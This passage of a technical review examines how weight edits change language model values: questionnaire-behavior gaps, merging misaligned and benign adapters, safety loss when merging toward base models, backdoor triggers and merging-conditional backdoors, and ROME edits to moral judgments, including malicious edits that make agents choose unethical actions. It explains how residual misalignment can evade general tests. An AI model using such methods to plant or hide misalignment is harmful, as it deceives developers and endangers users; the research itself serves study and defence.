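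Scores on personality questionnaires depend on the wording. Ma and colleagues rewrote the items of one short questionnaire in ten ways with the same meaning and gave each version to Qwen-2.5-7B. Its neuroticism score averaged 45 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 18. Relative to the scale, most of the drops from subtracting high-level vectors are larger than that standard deviation. Openness, for example, fell by almost half the available range. Sensitivity to wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the comparison is loose because the models and questionnaires differ.

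The more serious problem is that a model's description of itself poorly predicts what it does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared questionnaire scores with behavior in 12 chat models. The tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagrees. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% were in the same direction.

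They also tested an intervention, which is closer to what a weight edit does. Prompting the models to play an agreeable character sharply raised their questionnaire scores for agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to the user. Anyone looking only at the questionnaire would have concluded that the models had become more accommodating.

Questionnaires written for people may ask language models about the wrong things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things the models actually do, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. The answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behavior was only 0.09. Human raters agreed more about which models were cautious than about any other trait, yet the models'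 own scores for caution correlated at −0.14 with those ratings. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. These correlations compare different models, so an edit to one model could still change both its self-description and its behavior.

Sun, Baek and Kim avoided part of the problem by having GPT-4o rate open answers instead of asking the model to rate itself. But the questions still asked the model to describe itself, and so did their other main test, a 300-word self-introduction. In one experiment on an unrelated subject, they added personality vectors to a version of Llama that can read images, showed it photographs that people with a given trait had liked, and asked how each scene made it feel. Human judges found that the model with the matching trait generally responded more favorably than the one with the opposite trait. These responses come closer to measuring a value than a questionnaire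 score does, because the photographs had nothing to do with the dialogues used to create the vectors. But they tested only adding vectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether subtracting them would change such responses or just produce more disclaimers.

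## Merging a misaligned model with a benign one

Merging requires only a second model fine-tuned from the same starting model, whereas subtracting a task vector requires a model trained to show the unwanted behavior. If one model gives harmful answers and another doesn't, averaging their weights might produce a model with the skills of both and without the harmful answers. However, most people merge models just to combine skills, and may not know that one of the models is misaligned.

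### The arithmetic of a merge

With LoRA adapters, a merge mixes only the changes to the base model. If two adapters change the same matrix by $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_B$, their linear merge is

$$\Delta W(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_A+\lambda\,\Delta W_B .$$

The result is model A at $\lambda=0$, model B at $\lambda=1$, and an equally weighted mix at $\lambda=0.5$. If one set of changes is much larger than the other, it dominates even the equally weighted mix. In their experiments on misaligned models, Zhou and Rodolà therefore rescaled the benign partner so that its change to each matrix was as large as the misaligned adapter's.

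Other merging methods try to reduce interference, where one model's changes cancel or distort another's. TIES discards each model's smallest changes, picks the dominant sign for every weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

There is a mathematical reason to expect an average of two related models to work. Song and Zheng give a bound for the equal average of two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

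$$E\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\big(E(\theta_1)+E(\theta_2)\big)\;\le\;\tfrac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2 .$$

Here $E$ is the model's error on some set of data, and $K$ is an upper limit on how sharply that error curves as the weights change. Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights stay close to each other, which keeps the right-hand side small. But the bound covers only the total error on the chosen data, and two merged models with the same error could differ greatly in their dispositions.

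### Two misaligned parents

Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical and financial versions of the misaligned models described earlier. The two adapters learned different kinds of bad advice, but both cause emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that appears after narrow training. For comparison, Zhou and Rodolà also merged a misaligned adapter with a benign one fine-tuned on an unrelated, harmless task.

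The table shows how much broad misalignment remained after merging. Percentages are relative to the misaligned model's original rate when its partner was benign, and to the weighted average of the parents' rates when its partner was also misaligned.

| Partner's share ($\lambda$) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
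| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

In an equal mix, the misalignment almost entirely survived if both parents had it and almost entirely disappeared if only one did. Merging several models will therefore not average out a flaw they all share, even if each acquired it from different data. However, the two misaligned adapters came from the same set of model organisms, made with similar recipes. Models that became misaligned for unrelated reasons might have less in common, and their misalignment might be less likely to survive a merge.

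### Broad misalignment fades first

A misaligned adapter carries both broad misalignment and the narrow behavior it learned in training, and merging doesn't weaken the two at the same rate. Zhou and Rodolà measured broad misalignment with eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They measured the narrow behavior with versions of the same questions set in the field the adapter was trained on, so that the person who wants a quick buck is a doctor or a financial advisor.

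Merging the medical version of Qwen2.5-14B with a benign partner, weighted at 40%, kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the narrow behavior. A smaller repeat of the experiment gave 5% and 28%. Across four misaligned models and seven mixing weights, the merged model kept significantly more of the narrow behavior than of the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons, and significantly less in none. Merges with two other partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieving information, also kept more of the narrow behavior. Changing the judge's cutoff scores didn't reverse the result in any comparison.

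A developer who tested this merged model only on the general questions would find little wrong, even though it still gives harmful answers to medical questions at more than a third of the original rate.

Mixing training data instead of weights can mislead a tester in a similar way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers like code. They call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training data.

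Some of what Zhou and Rodolà count as narrow behavior may be a remnant of broad misalignment that survives only near the training subject. Many of their questions set in the training field don't ask for medical or financial advice. One, for example, offers the model a wish on behalf of someone who runs an investment fund. Either way, tests of a merged model should include prompts that resemble its parents' training data.

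Merging in a large enough share of the benign partner removes both behaviors from the test results. At $\lambda=0.5$, the narrow behavior had nearly gone too. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the retrieval adapter without rescaling, a share of just 10% eliminated both behaviors. Intermediate mixes produce the misleading results.

Even a clean result doesn't mean that the merge erased the misaligned change. In an equal mix, that change is still in the weights at half strength, and anyone who has the benign adapter can recover it exactly:

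$$\Delta W_A=2\,\Delta W(0.5)-\Delta W_B .$$

Zhou and Rodolà report no relearning test, so it is unclear how easily a little retraining would bring the misalignment back.

### Why averaging does not predict the gap

At $\lambda=0.4$, the merge multiplies the whole misaligned adapter by 0.6. If behavior changed in proportion to the weights, the model would keep 60% of both its broad and its narrow misalignment. It kept less than 60% of each, and uniform scaling can't explain why the two percentages differed.

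A simple example shows how one factor can have two effects. Suppose that a model normally prefers a good answer to a harmful one by 3 points. The medical adapter pushes it toward the harmful answer by 6 points on medical questions and 4 on general ones, so the harmful answer wins on both. After a merge with a benign partner at $\lambda=0.4$, the pushes shrink to

$$0.6\times 6=3.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\times 4=2.4 .$$

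The merged model still gives the harmful answer on medical questions but not on general ones. If the partner is instead a misaligned financial model that also adds 4 points to the harmful answer on general questions, the total there is $0.6\times4+0.4\times4=4$, and the broad misalignment survives. Real models choose answers with some randomness, so their rates of harmful answers would fall gradually instead of all at once.

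Zhou and Rodolà favor a different explanation, that the adapter stores the narrow behavior more redundantly. They randomly deleted numbers from each adapter's weight change, without merging. With 60% of the numbers left, the narrow behavior kept about 30% of its original rate in Qwen and 20% in Llama, while broad misalignment never kept more than about 10%. The narrow behavior survived better in all 30 comparisons. Both behaviors depended mostly on the largest changes. In Qwen, keeping the largest quarter of the numbers preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow behavior, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither.

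However, deleting numbers at random also weakens the adapter as a whole, so the test can't distinguish redundancy from a difference in strength between the two pushes. The results for DARE suggest that strength matters a lot. DARE also deletes changes at random, but it enlarges the rest to compensate, and it preserved both behaviors about as well as linear merging did. At $\lambda=0.3$ in Qwen, DARE kept 30% of the broad misalignment and 55% of the narrow behavior, compared with 34% and 50% for linear merging. TIES kept only 8% and 30%, even though it is designed to protect the skills of the merged models.

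Training adds the two behaviors in the opposite order. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) saved copies of models while fine-tuning them on insecure code. In the seven training runs that led to broad misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before the misalignment became detectable. We would expect this if broad misalignment requires a stronger change to the model than the narrow skill does, because a partly trained model and a diluted one both have a weaker version of the full change. The comparison is loose, since these models learned to write bad code rather than give bad advice, and small amounts of misalignment may have gone undetected earlier in training.

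*The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) merged Qwen3 models that answer directly with ones that reason at length, and also found that behavior didn't shift linearly from one style to the other as the mixing weight changed.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, tried to predict the effect of a merge before making it, mostly with image models. They calculated how fast a model's outputs would change as they began to add another model's task vector, then extrapolated linearly. For small additions, the predicted change had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the real change when they calculated it at the fine-tuned model receiving the vector, but only 0.12 when they calculated it at the shared starting model. In a few trials with language models, however, the starting model was more informative. For complete merges, one calculation at the receiving model reached a similarity of 0.67 to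 0.79, and two calculations along the path to the merge reached at least 0.96. Knowing the parents and the mixing weight is therefore a poor substitute for testing the merged model.

### An ability that no merge could recreate

Zhou and Rodolà also studied an ability that was weak in both parents. Activation oracles are adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's activations. One parent was trained to classify activations and the other to answer questions about system prompts. A third oracle was trained on both tasks together. The test was to find a secret word that another model had learned to hide, a task that none of the oracles had been trained on.

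In Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle found the secret word 23.7% of the time, and neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Zhou and Rodolà tried many ways of merging the two parents, and the merged models found the word between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification ability, measured above chance, but only 53% of its ability to find secret words.

There is a geometric reason for this limit. Every weighted merge of the two parents has the form $\alpha\,\Delta W_1+\beta\,\Delta W_2$, so however someone chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the result lies in the same plane within the space of all possible weight changes. The joint oracle's weight change, $\Delta W_{\text{joint}}$, lies mostly outside that plane. To find the closest merge, Zhou and Rodolà solved

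$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\lVert \Delta W_{\text{joint}}-\alpha\,\Delta W_1-\beta\,\Delta W_2\rVert^2 .$$

The best shared values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reproduced 37% of the joint change, measured by squared size, in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. Choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each matrix raised these figures by only three percentage points.

The part outside the plane found no secret words by itself. But when Zhou and Rodolà gradually added it to the closest merge, accuracy rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%. The missing ability therefore depended on a change that joint training had produced and neither parent contained.

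The same limit could apply to values, although the experiment measured only an ability. For example, if a model learns to be honest without being cruel only when it trains on honesty and kindness together, merging an honest model with a kind one might not produce that disposition.

### Diluting wanted values

Merging can dilute good behavior as well as bad. Companies train a base model, which only continues text, into an instruct model that follows requests and refuses some of them. This training also makes models overconfident. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruct models back toward their bases to correct the overconfidence. They measured safety with ToxiGen, the toxicity test used earlier, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Here, a higher ToxiGen score is safer, and a lower WMDP score is safer.

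| Share of base model | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen-2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen-2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pure instruct model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 10% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 100% (pure base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Giving the base model a 10% share of the merge lowered the ToxiGen score by 28 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, while scores for hazardous knowledge changed by less than four points. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the drop in ToxiGen score. In the main set of Gemma merges, the same share lowered the instruction-following score only from 77.1% to 76.2%, and made the model slightly more accurate and less overconfident on a test of academic knowledge.

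Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model can't be less safe than its base model, which anyone can already download. But in their own results, all of the merged Qwen models scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. The argument also matters little to users of an instruct model, who would compare the merged version with the safer model they had before.

The size of the first drop is suspicious, however. Gemma lost 28 points when the base model's share went from zero to 10%, but only 0.1 points when it went from 10% to 20%. The abrupt drop could be a real loss of safety, or it could come from a difference in how the test presented its questions to the pure instruct models and the merged ones. It would be worth repeating the test with identical prompts and with shares below 10%.

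The outcome was better when the aligned model was merged with a less safe one. *BYOL* (2026) describes models retrained for Chichewa and Māori, two languages with little training data. The retrained models did worst on tests of bias and toxicity, including ToxiGen. Merging them with the official Gemma-3 instruct model brought their scores close to that model's. The wanted behavior may have survived here because both models in these merges had instruction training, which a base model lacks.

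Merging can also preserve one wanted behavior while losing most of another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and another to refuse harmful requests disguised to get around safety training. The first graded 77.0% of prompts correctly, and the second refused 88.0% of the disguised requests. They then merged the two copies with equal weights, using four methods, including TIES. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the disguised requests but graded at most 12.9% of the medical prompts correctly.

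The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they did not directly oppose each other. But the refusal model had trained on about 29 times as many examples as the grader, and its weight changes were four to five times as large in every layer. This difference in size did not fully explain the poor grading. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on as few examples as the grader, three of the four methods still produced models that graded no more than 10.5% correctly. The fourth method's model reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate dropped to 29.2%.

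The grades don't quite establish Choudhary and colleagues' conclusion that refusal had overwritten the recognition of harm. Guessing among four levels would be right about a quarter of the time, so the two merged models with accuracy below 1% have probably stopped giving usable grades. The original Gemma-3-1B also scored only 0.3%, even though it refused some of the harmful requests. The merged models may still represent how harmful a prompt is, as the models with deleted refusal directions did, and a probe could test for that.

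Some attempts to combine values have gone better. In *Mix Data or Merge Models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making one model helpful, honest and harmless. Their merging method, which filters out small weight changes as noise and adjusts how much of each layer's change to keep, scored 2% to 5% better overall than training one model on mixed data. *Geometry of Values* (2026) used adapters trained to favor particular values and removed the part of each adapter's weight changes that came from learning to follow instructions, much as the work on toxicity separated shared and unique parts. Adding and subtracting the remaining changes reversed which value small models put first in moral dilemmas, with little loss of accuracy. Each dilemma offered only two options, so the result doesn't show whether the new priority would appear in ordinary conversation.

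### Planted triggers

A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears, then gives an answer an attacker chose. Merging looked like a promising defense in 2024, when *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues) found that averaging a backdoored model with others cut the attack's success rate by about 75% on average, with almost no loss of normal accuracy. The experiments covered models from BERT to Mistral-7B and mostly involved classifying short texts.

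Their results fit the pattern for emergent misalignment. When they merged five BERT models that each responded to a different trigger, the triggers lost most of their effect, even though none of the five was clean. One trigger sentence that had always worked on its original model worked 4% of the time on the merged one. The strength of the planted behavior also mattered. When the backdoored model had trained for three times as long as its clean partner, one attack still succeeded 67% of the time after merging.

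Nobody had designed these triggers with merging in mind. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews later attacks, including some that survive merging and others that appear only after it.

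## Rank-one editing of moral judgments

Rank-one editing usually changes a single matrix to alter a single association, such as what a model says cheating on an exam demonstrates, while merging changes every weight in which two models differ. The edit starts from one sentence and the word that should complete it, unlike the rank-one changes that researchers derived from steering vectors and refusal directions, which targeted general tendencies.

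*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to study how models store facts. ROME can change a model's completion of "The Space Needle is located in the city of" from the usual "Seattle" to "Paris". The same procedure works if the last word is a moral judgment instead of a city.

### A layer as a memory

Meng and colleagues first looked for the part of the model that recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 sentences about facts it knew. Adding random noise to the numbers representing the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Most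 of that effect came from the MLPs.

Meng et al. (2022), who introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), inferred that the middle-layer MLPs retrieve what the model has learned about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. An MLP has two matrices, and ROME edits the second, $W$, whose output is added to the residual stream. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that maps a key $k$, which identifies the subject, to a value $Wk$, which carries information about that subject.

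An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, record the input to $W$ at the last token of the name each time, and average these inputs to get $k_*$.
2. Find the value. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model complete the sentence with the new word. This is a small optimization that adjusts $v_*$ and leaves the weights alone. It also penalizes changes to how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that the subject keeps its other properties.
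3. Replace $W$ with a matrix $W'$ for which $W'k_*=v_*$.

### The smallest update

Many matrices satisfy that last condition, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs the rest of the memory. Let the columns of $K$ be keys from ordinary text and the columns of $V$ the values that belong to them. Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ already fits these pairs as well as any matrix can, which means that $WKK^\top=VK^\top$. Minimizing $\lVert W'K-V\rVert^2$ under the condition $W'k_*=v_*$ gives

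$$W'KK^\top=VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a column vector that enforces the condition. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ leaves $(W'-W)\,C=\Lambda k_*^\top$, so

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The change to the weights has rank one. The covariance matrix $C$ measures how heavily ordinary keys use each input direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it once from Wikipedia text and reuse it for every edit.

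The edit also affects other keys. Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, rewrite the formula to show how much, for use in image generators. For any key $k$, their version is equivalent to

$$W'k=Wk+s\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad s=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The number $s$ is the share of the edit that $k$ receives. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key orthogonal to it under the inner product defined by $C^{-1}$.

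A small example shows what this means for a moral judgment. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_*=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that $k_*$ is the key for "cheating on an exam", and that the two output numbers are the model's support for "dishonesty" and "creativity". Before the edit the output is $(3,1)$, so "dishonesty" wins. Here $C^{-1}k_*=(0.5,1)$, its product with $k_*$ is 2, and $\Lambda=(-1,1)$. The new matrix is

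$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0.5&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $W'k_*=(1,3)$ and "creativity" wins.

Suppose another phrase for the same act has the key $(2,0)$. Its cosine similarity to $k_*$ is 0.89, but its share of the edit is only 0.5, so its output moves from $(3,0)$ to $(2,1)$ and "dishonesty" still scores higher. A third key, $(2,-1)$, has a share of zero, so its output stays at $(3,-1)$.

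The outcome for the second phrase depends on the matrix $C$. Ordinary keys use the first input direction heavily, so ROME gives that direction less weight when recognizing the subject. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the second phrase would receive 0.8 of the edit, its output would be $(1.4,1.6)$, and "creativity" would score higher there too. $C$ protects unrelated memories, but it can also keep the edit from reaching other wordings of the same idea.

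For facts, the method performed well on its original tests. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 100.0% of the edited sentences and 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

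### From facts to moral judgments

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) applied ROME to moral judgments. The research was done in 2024, mostly on GPT-2 XL. Each edit consists of an action, a verb and a judgment, and replaces a common judgment with an unusual one. In one edit, cheating on an exam illustrates creativity instead of dishonesty. In another, paying for an item that someone left behind demonstrates interference instead of generosity.

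GPT-4 wrote the edits for four ethical frameworks. Deontology judges actions by rules, utilitarianism by their consequences, virtue ethics by the character they show, and care ethics by how they serve relationships and other people's needs. For each framework, GPT-4 listed 30 broad actions, such as keeping promises, and expanded them into 300 specific ones. It also wrote ten versions of each sentence with a different verb and ten with the action reworded. The scores below are averages over the 1,200 specific actions. A score of 1.00 means the model always gave the new judgment as its top answer.

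| Method | Edited sentence | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Separate model for edited cases (SERAC) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Examples placed in the prompt (IKE) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

ROME almost always succeeded on the edited sentence, but the edit carried over to only about a quarter of the reworded actions. This rate was similar across the four ethical frameworks, ranging from 0.23 for utilitarianism to 0.30 for deontology. Making 300 edits at once with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, produced nearly the same pattern, with scores of 0.93, 0.80 and 0.26.

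Ripa and Davies attribute the drop to how ROME identifies its subject. They used the whole action as the subject and took the key from its last token. "Bending the rules during an exam" produces a different key from "cheating on an exam", so it receives only part of the edit.

The same mechanism explains why rewording the verb does less harm. These models process text from left to right, and in the test sentences the action comes before the verb. The key at the end of "cheating on an exam" is therefore the same whether the next word is "demonstrates" or "showcases", and the edited matrix returns the same value. Any difference in the answer must arise later in the model. The score of 0.79 is weak evidence about whether the edited memory generalizes, because the test never used a new key.

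Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA's better results could mean that models spread moral reasoning across more of their weights than they do facts. The comparison with facts does not support this. Meng and colleagues' reworded sentences kept the subject's name, so their 96.4% for facts should be compared with 0.79 for moral judgments, not 0.27. An edit to a fact about the Space Needle might also fail if the prompt called it "Seattle's famous 1962 tower" instead of naming it. Part of the gap between 96.4% and 0.79 may come from scoring, since CounterMoral requires the new judgment to be the model's top answer, while the test on facts only required the new answer to rank above the old one.

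### One phrase or a value

An edit that changed a value would also change the model's decisions about other subjects. If the model now judged cheating to be creative, for example, it might excuse a student who plagiarized an essay or advise an employer to overlook a forged certificate. CounterMoral tests other descriptions of the same act instead of decisions like these. That test is much easier, and ROME still mostly fails it.

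The benchmark counts a change of values as an error. Each edit comes with ten neighboring sentences for which the old judgment should still hold. For example, if an edit makes the model describe stealing from a store as "social rebellion" instead of "criminal activity", the model should still describe embezzlement and tax evasion as criminal. A model that had adopted a new view of property in general would lose points. This scoring makes sense for someone who wants to correct one answer, but a perfect score would be evidence against a change of values.

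ROME did appear to leave the neighboring sentences alone, changing the relevant probabilities by 0.0004 on average. Ripa and Davies have doubts about this measure. Their first version gave every method the same score, so they switched to the absolute change in probability, and they describe both the method and the prompts as limited. The absolute change will also be small whenever an edit lowers a probability that was already low. If GPT-2 XL gave the old judgment a probability of 0.001, the edit could reduce it to zero and the score would still look excellent.

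The same weakness makes LoRA's result hard to interpret. Its 0.86 on reworded actions could mean that the model learned something about cheating, or that it now outputs "creativity" after a wide range of sentences. Meng and colleagues saw the second outcome when they fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on single facts. The new answer carried over to 96.6% of reworded sentences, but the model kept the correct answer for only 10.3% of similar subjects.

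Many of the edits may have had little existing judgment to change. Ripa and Davies compared the probabilities that unedited GPT-2 XL assigned to the common and unusual judgments. The model clearly preferred the common judgment for utilitarianism, but the two were about equally likely for care ethics and virtue ethics. In such cases, an edit that makes the model choose "interference" over "generosity" creates a preference where there was no clear one.

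GPT-2 XL was not trained as an assistant, so its completions are also weak evidence about how a modern chat model judges anything. Ripa and Davies repeated the ROME edits on the 120 broad actions with Llama-2-7b, a newer and larger model, though still from 2023. Its score for reworded actions was 0.47, compared with 0.30 for GPT-2 XL, and the two models had about the same score for reworded verbs. In larger models, different descriptions of an act may have more similar keys, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

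Work on facts gives another reason to think that ROME ties a word to a phrase. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) asked edited models different questions about the same subject. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, for example, they might ask when Microsoft was founded. In GPT-J, ROME raised the average probability of the inserted answer on such questions from 0.63% to 54.15%, although it was never a sensible reply. On questions about the same relation for other subjects, such as who founded Amazon, the inserted answer's probability was nearly unaffected, averaging 2.51% after the edit.

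If moral edits behave the same way, a model with the cheating edit might complete "Cheating on an exam usually leads to" with "creativity". Some of the success with reworded verbs could then come from the model producing the new word after any mention of the action, regardless of the verb. CounterMoral can't rule this out because it includes no sentences about the same action that call for a different kind of answer.

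ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. By the same logic, a model edited to complete "cheating on an exam demonstrates" with "creativity" may not mention cheating when someone asks for examples of creative behavior.

### Questions that take two steps

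Values usually affect decisions through intermediate steps. For example, to decide whether a student who cheated deserves a prize for honesty, a model has to judge the cheating and then use that judgment to decide about the prize. Researchers have studied the simplest version of this process using facts instead of moral judgments.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, edited one fact in GPT-J and asked questions that combined it with another. For example, a model edited to treat the Eiffel Tower as the world's tallest building should answer "France" when asked which country the tallest building is in. The edited fact was the first step in 240 questions and the second in 359. The prompts encouraged the model to answer without writing out its reasoning.

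| Edited layer | Direct question, fact used first | Two-step question, fact used first | Direct question, fact used second | Two-step question, fact used second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

The edits were much more successful on direct questions than on two-step ones. Some of the failures come from the order of the layers. To find the country of the tallest building, the model first has to identify the building, which happens partway through its layers. If an edit at layer 5 changes that building's location to Spain, the model has already passed layer 5 when it identifies the building, so it misses the edit. Editing a later layer would solve this problem, but those edits carry over poorly to new wordings. He et al. found that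 two wordings of the same question produced keys with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 5 and about 0.50 at layer 25.

Storing the fact in six layers raised the average score on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6% but seriously damaged the model. On a separate set of 100 facts, its score for leaving similar subjects unchanged fell from 76.3 with an edit to layer 5 to 17.0 with edits to all six layers, and its writing became very repetitive.

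An edit can also make the model give the inserted answer to questions that call for a different one. For example, a model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft may reply "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on multi-step questions, the average probability that GPT-J assigned to the inserted answer rose from 0.27% before the edit to 41.03% after it. A study by He and colleagues measured how often this error occurred when the edited fact was the first step. After an edit to layer 5, the inserted answer ranked above the correct one on 29.8% of the questions that the model could otherwise have answered correctly, compared with 3.2% in the unedited model.

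Models that write out their reasoning might do better, because each written step becomes a direct question. For example, an edited model could write that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower and then recall where the Eiffel Tower is. For moral judgments, the model would have to describe the act in nearly the same words used in the edit, and the results for reworded actions suggest that small differences in wording could make this fail.

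### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

ROME's success at editing facts seemed to confirm that Meng and colleagues had found where models store them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much restoring the MLP activations around that layer recovered the right answer, and how well a ROME edit to that layer worked.

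The success of an edit was almost unrelated to where the fact seemed to be stored. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that seemed to be stored there (a correlation of −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding where each fact seemed to be stored raised this to 94.8%.

An edit can therefore work well in a layer that had no special role in producing the old answer. A likely explanation is that ROME adds a signal strong enough to outweigh the original one, wherever that comes from. He and colleagues found support for this in GPT-J, where the old answer was still among the model's ten most likely next words after 46% of the edits, so it seems to have been suppressed rather than removed.

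A successful edit doesn't reveal where a model stores a moral judgment, and a failed one doesn't show that the judgment is spread over many layers. Ripa and Davies used the default layer of their editing software for every action. Testing other layers might have improved ROME's scores somewhat, but Hase and colleagues' results suggest that locating each judgment first would not have helped much.

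### Editing how agents say they would act

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports much broader effects in newer models. The researchers used ROME and other methods to edit the ethical behavior of agents, meaning models that choose actions. They tested nine open-weight models, including Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 1,001 moral scenarios from ten datasets.

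Some edits changed what the model would do in a situation. In one scenario, a student discussing a group project can share the credit or exaggerate their own part, and a malicious edit makes the model choose to exaggerate. Other edits changed how the model judged an action someone had already taken. Huang and colleagues report that ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning were highly effective at moving the model toward either good or bad behavior. Judgments about justice and virtue changed most easily, and judgments based on duties changed least.

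They then made a single edit and measured the model's accuracy on other moral scenarios, repeating this with five different edits. Accuracy shifted across several datasets, and they concluded that one edit can change a model's moral alignment in general. That conclusion conflicts with CounterMoral, which suggests that ROME can't do this.

Such a broad effect is possible in principle. In the experiments mentioned at the start, a single rank-one adapter made a model give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects. But those adapters were trained on datasets of bad answers, whereas a ROME edit is fitted to one sentence.

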